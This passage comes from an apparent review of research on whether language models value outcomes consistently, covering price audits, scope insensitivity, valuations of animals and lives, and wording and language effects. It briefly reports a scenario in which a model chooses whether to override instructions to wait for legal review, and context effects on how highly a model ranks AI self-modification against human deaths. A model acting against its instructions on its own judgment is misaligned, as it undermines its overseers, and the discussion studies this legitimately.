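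Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring steps may still be too alike for a model to tell apart reliably. The direct comparisons make this less likely but don't rule it out, because a model may notice a slight difference only when it sees both versions.

### A more forgiving measure

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, placed nine models in three scenarios, each with one decision and five levels of rising stakes. In one scenario, a model monitoring a chemical leak had to choose between intervening and following its instructions to wait for legal review. The possible harm rose from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They measured how far a model's response reversed direction as the stakes rose, instead of counting any single reversal as a failure.

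Their score is

M = N / (T − E),

where N is the change in the decision rate between the lowest and highest stakes, T is the total movement up and down along the way, and E is the extra movement that chance alone would produce. If the reversals are no larger than chance would explain, M is 1. Suppose a model intervenes 20%, 40%, 35%, 60% and 80% of the time as the harm grows. N is 60 points and T is 70, so M is about 0.86 before the correction for chance. Ajayi and colleagues' test would simply fail this curve.

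Only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and scenario scored below 0.9, and all nine models scored 1.0 on the chemical leak. As with strict monotonicity, a model can score well by never changing its decision. Several models consistently intervened at every level of harm, as an engineer in the scenario had asked. But every model that wasn't already intervening every time did so more often as the harm grew.

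Libert and colleagues also averaged five wordings at each level before looking for reversals, so an odd phrase in one version mattered less. The ladder study used only one wording for each step, which may explain some of its dips. Averaging didn't remove every reversal. In a scenario about selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, GPT-5.4 recommended the sale less often as the price rose, then more often at the highest price, which was half her monthly pension.

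### People who pay the same for more birds

People can be insensitive to quantity. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, Exxon funded research on whether surveys could measure the value of natural resources that people don't use. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), researchers asked shoppers at two malls near Atlanta what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. They told separate groups that covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

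| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

The average payment works out to 4 cents per bird for the smallest group and about a twentieth of a cent per bird for the largest. Individual answers varied a great deal, so the $8 difference between the average payments for these two groups could easily be chance. But if payments had been proportional to the number of birds, the average for the largest group would have been $8,000, which the data clearly rule out.

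These averages would fail the strict test because $78 is less than $80, though that difference is well within sampling error. The medians would pass, even though they don't change at all with the number of birds.

Later surveys have found some response to quantity, but often a weak one. Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods…*, examined 21 studies that allowed them to calculate an elasticity, the percentage rise in payments when the amount rises by 1%. In 12 of them the elasticity was below 0.2, so ten times as much of a good raised payments by less than 60%. For the birds it was about 0.02. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. The only statistically significant difference was between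 what people would pay to avoid a very large spill and what they would pay to avoid a small one.

Burrows and colleagues think many people pay partly for the warm glow of supporting a good cause, which doesn't depend on the number of birds. But Chung (2025) found that people's valuations of remote ecosystems did respond to the amount at stake when they saw it in immersive virtual reality, and that high-quality video worked about as well at much lower cost.

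Kevin Boyle, one of the economists behind the bird study, offered another explanation in a foreword to its 2010 edition. Each shopper saw only one number of birds, whereas people in a market can compare options. Someone who knows only that a policy would save 20,000 birds may have little idea whether that is a lot.

Language models show a similar effect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026), models rated how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. The paper describes the ratings as proportional to the amount raised to a power ρ. When ρ is 1, ratings are proportional to the amount, and when ρ is 0, the amount has no effect. For GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when they rated each amount alone, and between 0.87 and 0.98 when they rated all the amounts together. Multiplying the money by ten therefore increased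 a rating by about half in the first case and multiplied it by seven or more in the second.

The amounts were the same in both conditions, so seeing them together must have changed the ratings. It is reasonable for each extra pound to add less, and rating how a win feels is different from judging how good an outcome is, but neither point explains the difference between conditions. The ladder study found a similar contrast between nearly perfect choices when two steps were compared directly and many dips when each step appeared only beside an unrelated outcome. If a model barely responds to a step seen by itself, a minor detail of wording can affect its answer more than the difference between that step and the next.

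The two kinds of failure would still affect a council's decision differently. A person who pays $80 to save any number of birds undervalues the larger projects. A model with a dip in its curve might choose a modest wetland restoration over a clinic, then choose the clinic over a better restoration of the same wetland.

### Does coherence grow with scale?

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that more capable models have more coherent values. The ladder results count against a broad version of that claim. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4, whether reasoning was on or off. Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, which are tiny by current standards, scored about as well as the standard GPT-5.4 did with reasoning on.

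This is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the study includes several sizes of only one model family. Ajayi and colleagues note that the effect is also hard to isolate because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, a process called distillation. They suggest that distillation may even make the smaller models more coherent, but they did not test this.

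The GPT-5.4 models did improve with size on the direct comparisons between steps. With reasoning off, accuracy was 95.8% for Nano, 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for the standard model. Larger models may therefore get better at recognising which of two outcomes is better without becoming equally reliable when each outcome is compared with a third.

That would also fit the earlier findings, because small reversals between neighbouring steps rarely change which outcome a model chooses. Mazeika and colleagues' evidence that larger models have a clearer rough order of preferences still holds, but it doesn't show that those models respond consistently to small improvements. To test that, researchers would need several sizes of model trained the same way, several wordings of each step, and alternatives close enough in value that the steps could change the choice.

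## Asking models for prices

Money is the usual unit for comparing outcomes as different as saving a wetland and keeping a clinic open. Unlike the scores fitted to pairwise choices, it has a natural zero, the value of getting nothing. If a model answers that a council should pay up to £9 million to save the wetland and up to £6 million to keep the clinic open, saving the wetland is worth 1.5 times as much at those prices. The council can rely on the prices only if they agree with the model's other answers about money.

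### What the answers have to satisfy

A model that values a wetland at £9 million should accept an offer to save it for £8 million and refuse one for £10 million.

Its prices should also fit its comparisons between offers. Suppose that saving the wetland would cost £7 million and keeping the clinic open would cost £2 million. The wetland is worth £2 million more than it costs and the clinic £4 million more, so the clinic is the better deal by £2 million. If someone asks how much the clinic's cost could rise before the two deals became equally good, the model should answer £2 million. In symbols, if V is the highest price the model would pay and c is the cost,

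rise = (V_clinic − c_clinic) − (V_wetland − c_wetland).

Just as ratios have to multiply correctly, these differences have to add up. If a deal on a theatre is £0.5 million better than the wetland deal, and the clinic deal is £1.5 million better than the theatre deal, then the clinic deal must be £2 million better than the wetland deal.

All of this assumes that each pound matters equally to the council, however many it has already spent. Economists call this quasi-linear utility. The assumption is reasonable for small sums but fails for large ones, since a council with £8 million cannot pay £9 million for anything, however valuable.

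### Testing six models on one dollar scale

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models' answers satisfy these equalities for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each model read a short description of a user, such as someone whose main priority is a low fare, and answered questions in dollars. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Others gave two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

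The researchers let each item have its own value and assumed nothing about how that value depends on, say, the length of a flight. Their only restriction was quasi-linear utility, so a failure can't come from choosing the wrong formula for how travellers value time.

The price test uses 48 pairs of offers and compares the model's direct answer for each pair with the answer implied by its two maximum prices. Suppose a model answers that the user would pay at most $400 for a flight listed at $360, and at most $450 for one listed at $380. The first flight is worth $40 more than its fare and the second $70 more, so the second fare could rise by $30 before the two offers were equally good. If the model answers $10 when asked directly how much the second fare could rise, its answers conflict by $20.

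A detour test uses only the second kind of question. It compares the direct answer for a pair with the sum of two answers that go through a third offer. Each pair had two detours, so there were 96 detour tests, along with 48 price tests.

Because a model's answers vary, Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate conversations, for a total of 4,500 answers per model, and compared the averages. A model failed a test if the 95% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. A perfectly consistent model would fail about 5% of the tests by chance, or roughly five detour tests and two price tests.

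| Model | Detour tests failed (of 96) | Price tests failed (of 48) | Price tests that reversed the better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 (69%) | 41 (85%) | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 (53%) | 37 (77%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 (39%) | 40 (83%) | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 (40%) | 31 (65%) | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 (55%) | 42 (88%) | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 (6%) | 20 (42%) | 1 |

The last column counts the pairs in which the two methods clearly favour different offers. In six of the 48 pairs, a travel or housing assistant would recommend one offer if it relied on Opus 4.8's maximum prices and the other if it relied on the model's direct comparisons.

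The failure rates measure how often a contradiction is certain, not how large it is. To measure size, Ford and colleagues looked for the set of values, one per item, that came closest to all of a model's average answers. They did this separately for nine groups (three kinds of item, each with three user descriptions) and reported the typical remaining error. Depending on the model, this error averaged 2% to 5% of the listed prices for flights, 2% to 6% for apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

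They then tested whether noise could explain these errors. They simulated 2,000 sets of answers that fitted one scale perfectly except for the same random variation as in the model's answers, and found the best values for each set. A group failed if the simulated errors were almost never as large as the real one. With a stricter threshold to allow for nine tests per model, five models failed in all nine groups and Qwen failed in four.

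Qwen looks like the most consistent model in the table because its answers were noisier. Its remaining errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six models. For apartments and a user who wanted a low rent, its error was $67 a month, and noise alone would produce an error at least that large 38% of the time. For noise to cause such an error, single answers to the same question would have to vary by about $380. With that much noise, 15 answers are too few to reveal a contradiction of ordinary size. Opus 4.8 had the smallest error of any model for apartments, at 1.6% of the rent, but failed the most detour tests because its answers were steadier, which makes even small conflicts detectable.

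The hotel errors are harder to interpret. The hotel rooms differed only in their star rating, so the fit had three values to adjust for 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers about flights. If every answer were off by a similar amount, the extra values would reduce the flight errors by only about a quarter, so they can't account for most of the difference. The hotel offers were also strange, because they combined ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars with prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, and one was a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

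Some failed price tests may not be real contradictions. If the user wants a cheap flight, a model might treat "the most they would pay" as a budget rather than as what the flight is worth to them. The audit assumes that no such budget applies. This explanation doesn't apply to the detour tests, in which models are never asked for a maximum price, yet four of the six models failed between 39% and 55% of those tests and Opus 4.8 failed 69%.

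In a separate check, the researchers split four changes, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into several steps and added up the model's answers for each step. Depending on the model, the sum differed from its answer for the whole change by 0.5% to 8% of the average price with two steps, and by 10% to 36% with 16 steps. Small errors in the same direction would have this effect, but four examples are too few to establish a general rule.

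### What a tonne of carbon should cost

Most environmental damage has no market price, unlike flights and hotel rooms. *Greener Than Humans?* asked 31 models, in German, how many euros emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost and what a tonne costs society. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage at €300 a tonne for 2024. Most of the models' answers were between €50 and €200.

Eleven models answered both questions with €100 or less, close to the average price of an EU emissions permit in 2025 (€73.43). They may have been repeating the market price. That price depends on how many permits the EU issues, so it can be far below the cost of the damage from a tonne of emissions.

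The €300 figure isn't the only correct answer either, because it assumes that effects on people count for 1% less for each year further in the future they occur. Much of the damage is far off, so a higher rate would give a lower figure. A model that answers €150 might be using a higher rate, but its answer wouldn't show this because the questions allowed only a number.

Most models' estimates of the damage done by a tonne are at or above the price they recommend for it. The two figures can differ without the kind of contradiction found in the dollar audit, because someone could think that a tonne does €200 of damage and still favour a price of €100 to protect poorer households. But the difference matters to an analyst, since a scheme that costs €1.5 million and avoids 10,000 tonnes is worthwhile at €200 a tonne but not at €100.

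The models' prices for nitrogen and phosphorus varied much more, from a few euros to thousands. The agency's values are €106,806 for nitrogen and €92,765 for phosphorus, and only a handful of models came close. The same model's answers about investment in preserving ecosystems could also differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether the question was in billions or trillions. The researchers warn that the models may have misunderstood these questions or may handle large numbers badly.

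The models therefore agreed much more closely about carbon dioxide, which has a widely published price, than about the two pollutants that lack one. Wetlands and theatres are more like those two pollutants. If a government set a shadow price for them, the models could repeat it without weighing the loss themselves.

### The price of a user's inconvenience

Researchers can also infer a price from a model's choices without asking for a number. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) did this for hotel rooms and found that larger models' choices implied meaningful prices, though these were generally higher than the human prices used for comparison.

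Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, used the same idea to price discomfort. They told six models, all now old, to act as an assistant and decide whether a user should accept a payment for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful electric shock. The payments ranged from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, and each model answered yes or no five times at each step. The price is the payment at which a curve fitted to the answers reaches 50% acceptance.

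| Model | Waiting 60 minutes | Walking 5 km | Waiting 60 minutes for food | Shock at half of pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.57 | €2.15 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.64 | €4.19 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.03 | €5.93 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €22.25 | €23.18 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.84 | under €0.10 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €8.57 | €52.47 | €4.77 |

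Because the table prices every discomfort in euros, it can also be used to compare one discomfort with another. One shock is as bad as 28 one-hour waits by GPT-4o's prices, but less than half as bad as a single one-hour wait by Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. A user would want to know which of these ratios an assistant was applying, even though neither is a contradiction.

Walking 5 km takes about an hour, so Cedro and colleagues compare the first two columns as a check. They report that only GPT-4o gives considerably different prices for the two. GPT-4o has the largest gap in euros, but Gemini has a larger gap as a ratio. Gemini's price for the walk is 13 times its price for the wait, while GPT-4o's is four times.

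Some choices don't fit any single price. Every model, in at least one scenario, tended to reject or undervalue payments that involved no discomfort, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often replied that the offer was suspicious. People also turn down free money because they suspect a catch, so this might be sensible caution. DeepSeek-V3 in the waiting scenario and Llama in the food scenario also suddenly refused payments of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, which is harder to defend. A fitted curve smooths over such refusals, so the price doesn't reflect them.

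Both problems became less common when the models reasoned before answering, but their prices also changed. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from €7.95 to €0.55. Changing the language of the question had the largest effects. Llama's price for the wait stayed at €0.96 whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, but rose above €1,000 when the question was in Chinese.

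### Paying fuel to spare an animal

In the studies so far, the model sets a price for someone else, whereas *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) made models give up their own supplies. Nine models each played a simple farm game in which two tractors harvest corn. When an animal blocked the route, the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or swerve, which usually used 2 units. A tractor might start with 208 units, enough to harvest the whole field without hitting anything.

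The rocks tested whether models understood the task. Hitting one cost 10 units and damaged the tractor, and all the models avoided rocks at least 99% of the time. Hay bales cost nothing to flatten, so they tested whether a model would pay to avoid any obstacle or only an animal.

The researchers used two sets of instructions. In one, they told the model that its team would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and morality, but did not define morality. In the other, they left out morality. The table shows how often each model drove over what was in its way.

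| Model | Animals, morality scored | Hay bales, morality scored | Animals, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 1% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 95% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 97% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 100% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 100% | 92.2% |
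| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 99% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol paid to avoid hay bales as readily as animals, so its low rate of flattening animals is weak evidence of how it values an animal's life. Haiku 4.5 flattened 95% of bales but under 5% of animals, which is much better evidence that the animal affected its choice.

If a model valued each animal at a fixed amount of fuel, it would always swerve when that took less fuel and never when it took more. Brazilek and colleagues looked for such a threshold by varying the fuel used by a swerve from 1 to 8 units. Sonnet 5 killed 17% of animals at 1 unit and 38.7% at 8. This suggests that the amount of fuel changed its decision in only about one encounter in five. In most of the others, it would have swerved at any amount in the range, and in the rest it drove on even at 1 unit. Between 2 and 8 units, a 1% increase in the fuel required raised the share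 of animals it killed by about half a percent. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals at 8 units, and the share GPT-5 mini spared hardly changed across the range.

One reason a single threshold might not appear is that the animals differ. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points, and boars more often than pigs. This may be because farm animals are a farmer's property. But some models also drove over animals when swerving cost nothing, which is inconsistent with giving the animals any value.

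Fuel is also a poor measure of what a model would give up, because no tractor ran out of it. Terra delivered the most crops while sparing nearly every animal. A model that spends 8 units of fuel to spare an opossum may be spending fuel it doesn't need, so its choices don't show how much corn it would sacrifice. The researchers acknowledge that the models could not tell whether fuel would run short.

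The instructions affected the models' choices far more than the amount of fuel at stake. For Terra, an animal was nearly always worth more than 8 units of fuel when morality counted towards the score and less than 2 when the instructions left morality out. This need not be inconsistent, since a driver may reasonably do what the job rewards. The effect of four lines about how to drive the tractor is harder to explain, because they never mention animals. With those lines, Sonnet 5 killed 18% of the animals it met and Gemini killed 39%, compared with about 3% and 4% without them. Neutral text of the same length had no such effect on Gemini, so the added length did not cause Gemini's increase.

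### Matching the prices people put on their lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues had both people and GPT-5.4 choose between life stories, so they can compare the model's prices with people's. They collected the model's choices before publishing any human results, so the model could not have learned those results from their paper.

To price a feature such as a longer life, they divided its effect on choices by the effect of income. This cancels out any noise that weakens every effect equally. The table sets each human figure to 1. The first three rows come from the paper, and the rest follow from them by division.

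| | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Price of longevity in income | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Price of hardship in income | 0.69 | 1.75 |
| Longevity relative to hardship | 2.1 | 1.3 |

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its price for longevity was too high and its price for hardship too low, so it gave longevity about twice as much weight relative to hardship as people do. With reasoning, both prices were too high, but their ratio was closer to the human one. The prices were too high partly because the model responded less to income when reasoning, and since prices are measured in income, a weaker response to it raises all of them. These figures are rough because the human response to hardship is uncertain by about 20%.

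Reasoning made the model better at predicting which life people would choose, although its prices were less accurate. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps a model pick out the most striking features of a story, while trade-offs between income and longevity may depend more on intuition.

The model also chose more consistently than the participants. When participants saw the same pair of stories again four weeks later, they made the same choice 74% of the time, compared with about 92% for GPT-5.4 answering directly and 94% with reasoning. After separating noise from real disagreement between people, the researchers estimate that the model picked the life most people truly prefer in 86% of pairs when answering directly and 92% with reasoning.

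This is the best evidence here that models can put a sensible price on something that has no market. But these prices are averages, and Ford and colleagues' tests show that answers to different questions can conflict even when the averages are sensible.

### People's prices conflict too

People's stated prices are a flawed standard for reasons beyond their weak response to quantity. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2019) combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical prices differed from what people actually paid by 21% on average, and were usually too high. Indirect methods overestimated real prices more than direct questions did. Showing people an arbitrary number beforehand can also pull their stated price towards it, although *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) notes that later experiments found weaker and less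 consistent effects than early ones.

The best-known conflict is between willingness to pay for a thing and willingness to accept, the least someone would take to give it up. People ask for much more to give up a cheap mug than they would pay for it, though the two amounts should be almost equal. *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) found that the gap is smaller for ordinary private goods than for public goods and others without a market. According to Rotteveel and colleagues (2020), that analysis put the average ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay at 3.28, and at 6.23 for environmental goods. Their own review of healthcare, *Valuing healthcare goods and services*, found a mean ratio of 1.73.

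Gaps of this size could reverse how someone ranks a wetland and a clinic. Suppose they would pay £20 a year to protect the wetland and £40 to keep the clinic. If those average ratios applied, they would want about £125 a year to give up the wetland but only £69 to give up the clinic.

Some of the gap is reasonable. A person's income limits what they can pay but not what they can demand, and for something irreplaceable the two amounts may be far apart. Tunçel and Hammitt found that the gap shrinks when people have experience valuing the good in a market or over repeated trials. The cause of the gap is still in dispute. A common explanation had been that people dislike losses, but *Reference Dependence and the Structure of the WTA/WTP Gap* (2026) points to evidence that the gap isn't correlated with a dislike of losses in gambles.

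Some models show the opposite gap. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asked several models, including small ones such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, for buying and selling prices of everyday goods. All of them would sell for less than they would pay. The human gap mostly prevents trades, since someone who would buy a mug for at most £4 and sell it for at least £6 will often do neither. A model that would buy the mug for £6 and sell it for £4 could lose £2 each time a trader sold it the mug and bought it back.

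Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so there is no human failure rate to compare with the models' 42% to 88% on the price tests. People might well fail many of them too. An assistant acting for a person would still have to choose between its two answers, because each could lead it to buy a different flight.

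## How wording, language and context change the valuations

A model can give the same valuation every time someone repeats a question but a different one when someone rewords it. Suppose it always answers that losing a wetland is four times as bad as losing a clinic. If everyone typed the same sentence, this shows only that the sentence reliably produces that answer. A council's staff will each phrase the question differently, so they need to know whether the answer stays the same when the wording changes. The best-known dispute about this concerns exchange rates between human lives.

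### What is a life worth to GPT-4o?

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. They inferred these rates from the model's many choices between groups of different sizes, using the logarithmic curves described earlier. They note that the model may deny any such preference if asked outright.

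On a logarithmic curve, a rate of ten means that changing the nationality affects the model's choice as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. The rate could be that high because nationality has a large effect or because the number of lives has a small one. Models can respond weakly to amounts, as the ratings of small and large prizes showed, so even a slight preference for one group could produce a large rate.

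A critic reran the experiment with the published code and then changed the wording. The original options mentioned only the people saved, for example 600 Christians or 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness. The new options also said that the other group would die. The two versions mean the same thing if the original question was about whom to save, but GPT-4o's rates were very different.

| Value of one life | Original wording | Deaths stated |
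|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, relative to Japanese | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American, relative to Japanese | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim, relative to atheist | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian, relative to atheist | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them shrank. One Nigerian life was valued at about 12 American lives with the original wording and 2 with the new wording.

The critic's explanation was that the original prompt asks about news. It describes the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. News can be unwelcome for reasons unrelated to the value of a life. For instance, hearing that an American has survived malaria suggests that malaria may be spreading in the United States, so someone could prefer to hear that a Nigerian has survived it and still value both lives equally. Stating the deaths makes the question more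 like a choice of whom to save.

The paper's first author replied that the team had meant the model to compare the states of the world that each piece of news implied. The author thought the malaria example did not apply, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses. The author also thought the prompt made it clear enough that only one group would be saved, since it described people "who would otherwise die". The critic answered that, judging by the published code, the paper's figure seemed to come from a version of the prompt without that phrase. The critic also asked why spelling out the trade-off shrank the gaps so much if it was already clear, but the author did not answer.

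The malaria example is probably weaker for terminal illness in general, but the ten-to-one figure is doubtful on either reading of the original wording. If that wording measured which news was more welcome, its rates are not the values of lives. If it measured whom to save, the rates depend too much on the wording for any one of them to be taken as the model's value. The new wording also puts both numbers in both options, which could have made the number of lives count for more without making nationality count for less.

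The author agreed that models don't have a single utility function and added, without giving figures, that letting the model reason first brought the rates much closer to 1. This result suggests that rates based on one-letter answers may not predict what a model would choose after reasoning.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how the available answers affect a model's choices. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a five-point scale, and it chose the midpoint, "No preference", for every pair. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. They conclude that forcing a choice can create an apparent hierarchy. However, a model trained not to favour any nationality might also choose "No preference" when it slightly favoured one. The test also did not estimate exchange rates between lives in different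 countries. A habit for breaking ties could explain a ranking of countries, but it would not by itself make a model choose to save fewer lives over many more.

A later run of nearly the same exchange-rate test on newer models found large differences between them. Grok 4 Fast valued people of different races and sexes about equally. GPT-5 valued the lives of most racial groups about equally, but valued white lives at one-twentieth as much. The objections about news and trade-offs apply to these rates too.

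That run also tested the effect of wording by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans, but ranked "illegal aliens" below native-born Americans. The two labels describe largely the same people, so changing the label changed their value by a factor of more than 40. The model may have been responding to the attitude that each label usually conveys.

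### The same choice inside a different task

Models often have to weigh outcomes while doing another task, such as writing an article. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same forced choices inside four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. They tested five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and let each reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

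In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has cooler people. The other two were more factual: which country is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. The researchers compared each pair of contexts for each model and question, and 37% of the 300 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

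In tests of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, paraphrasing the question in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, in 5%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Testing only paraphrases and temperature could therefore make a model's preferences look stable when they change with context.

A statistically significant difference can still be small, especially if a model's answers vary little. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries changed between contexts by about 1.9 places on matters of taste and by 0.4 places on the factual questions.

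Some of these changes may come from how a model handles facts rather than from its values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers significantly in 14 of 20 comparisons on the two factual questions, compared with 19 of 40 on the matters of taste. Life expectancy doesn't depend on whether one is writing a news article or a Reddit post, so the context must sometimes affect which facts a model recalls or how it uses them.

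The second experiment covered 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues used, including deaths prevented, money, animals saved and the shutdown of an AI. The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Rankings within a category were less stable. For outcomes about human life, the correlation between the two most different contexts averaged 0.71 across the models.

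The relative sizes of the utilities changed more. Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero, divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of five contexts, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 3.68 times the smallest.

These figures somewhat overstate the effect of context. The highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest, and a ratio can become enormous when one utility is close to zero. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. The ratios also come from a fitted scale, and distances on that scale may not measure amounts. But a factor of 2.47 is about the difference between valuing a wetland at 5 theatres and at 12, which was enough to reverse the council's decision on the flood scheme.

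Context can also affect choices that matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

It isn't clear that the model's values change in these cases. A model writing for Reddit may choose what it predicts Reddit users want to read, as a human ghostwriter would. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. The distinction may not matter much to a council, because either way it could get two different valuations of the wetland if it asks for a briefing on the flood scheme and then for a press release.

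Asking a neutral question, with no task specified, does not reveal a model's general preferences. Compared with their averages across contexts, all five models ranked Global North countries higher in the neutral version and Global South countries higher in the video script. Researchers usually use the neutral version, but its results were often further from the average than those of the other contexts.

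These findings are compatible with the robustness checks in the original study. Mazeika and colleagues varied the phrasing, the punctuation and the labels of the options, and also put the question after unrelated software engineering logs, and the utilities remained highly correlated. But because the outcomes were so varied, the correlation mostly reflects their broad order, and it can stay close to 1 while the exchange rate between two particular outcomes doubles.

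### Changing the language

The same checks included translations into six other languages, and GPT-4o's utilities again stayed highly correlated. The payments for inconvenience that Cedro and colleagues measured were less stable. Switching from English raised them in every case except GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese, sometimes up to 100-fold. The researchers considered whether the models were adjusting for the cost of living where each language is spoken, but the pattern did not clearly fit that explanation.

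Prices can change a lot even when the correlation is high. If every price were ten times higher in Dutch than in English, the two sets of prices would correlate perfectly and the ratios between discomforts would be the same. But an assistant would turn down some offers in Dutch that it would accept in English.

Newer models still give different valuations in different languages. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model from each family in four languages. The models scored topics from 0 to 100 on how important and positive each topic is for society, 20 times in each language. With Arabic prompts, scores were generally lower for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher for religion, Islam and Christianity. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed comparatively little.

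The word "society" may explain part of this. Someone who asks in Arabic which things are good for society could mean an Arabic-speaking society, and a model might answer with that society's prevailing views. The translations may also differ slightly in meaning. A clearer test would name the same society in every language. If the scores still differed, the cause could not be that the model was answering about a different society.

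The two larger models' scores varied more between languages than those of their smaller counterparts, with average standard deviations of 6.0 and 6.9 points against 4.2 for both smaller models, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave nearly every topic a score of about 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer all 20 times. Its low variation may reflect a tendency to avoid judging the topics rather than steadier values.

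### Repeating a question and retelling it

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, measured both kinds of stability in the same eight models. Each question specified two of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, a field such as healthcare or defence, and how severe and urgent the situation was. The model wrote a dilemma in which the two values conflicted and then chose between them. It did this five times for each description, with a new story each time.

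All five choices agreed in 57.4% to 69.2% of sets, depending on the model. When Lee repeated identical questions three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is told, not from randomness.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, because five answers are more likely to include a disagreement than two. When four of the five choices agree, 6 of the 10 pairs match, and when three agree, 4 of the 10 do. Based on these counts, any two versions of a dilemma led to the same choice between 74% and 83% of the time for the least consistent model, and between 82% and 88% of the time for the most consistent. The models were still less stable across versions than on a retest, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the published figures.

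Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every set, and takes this as evidence of stable majority preferences. But each choice had only two options, so at least three of any five must agree, even if the model chooses at random.

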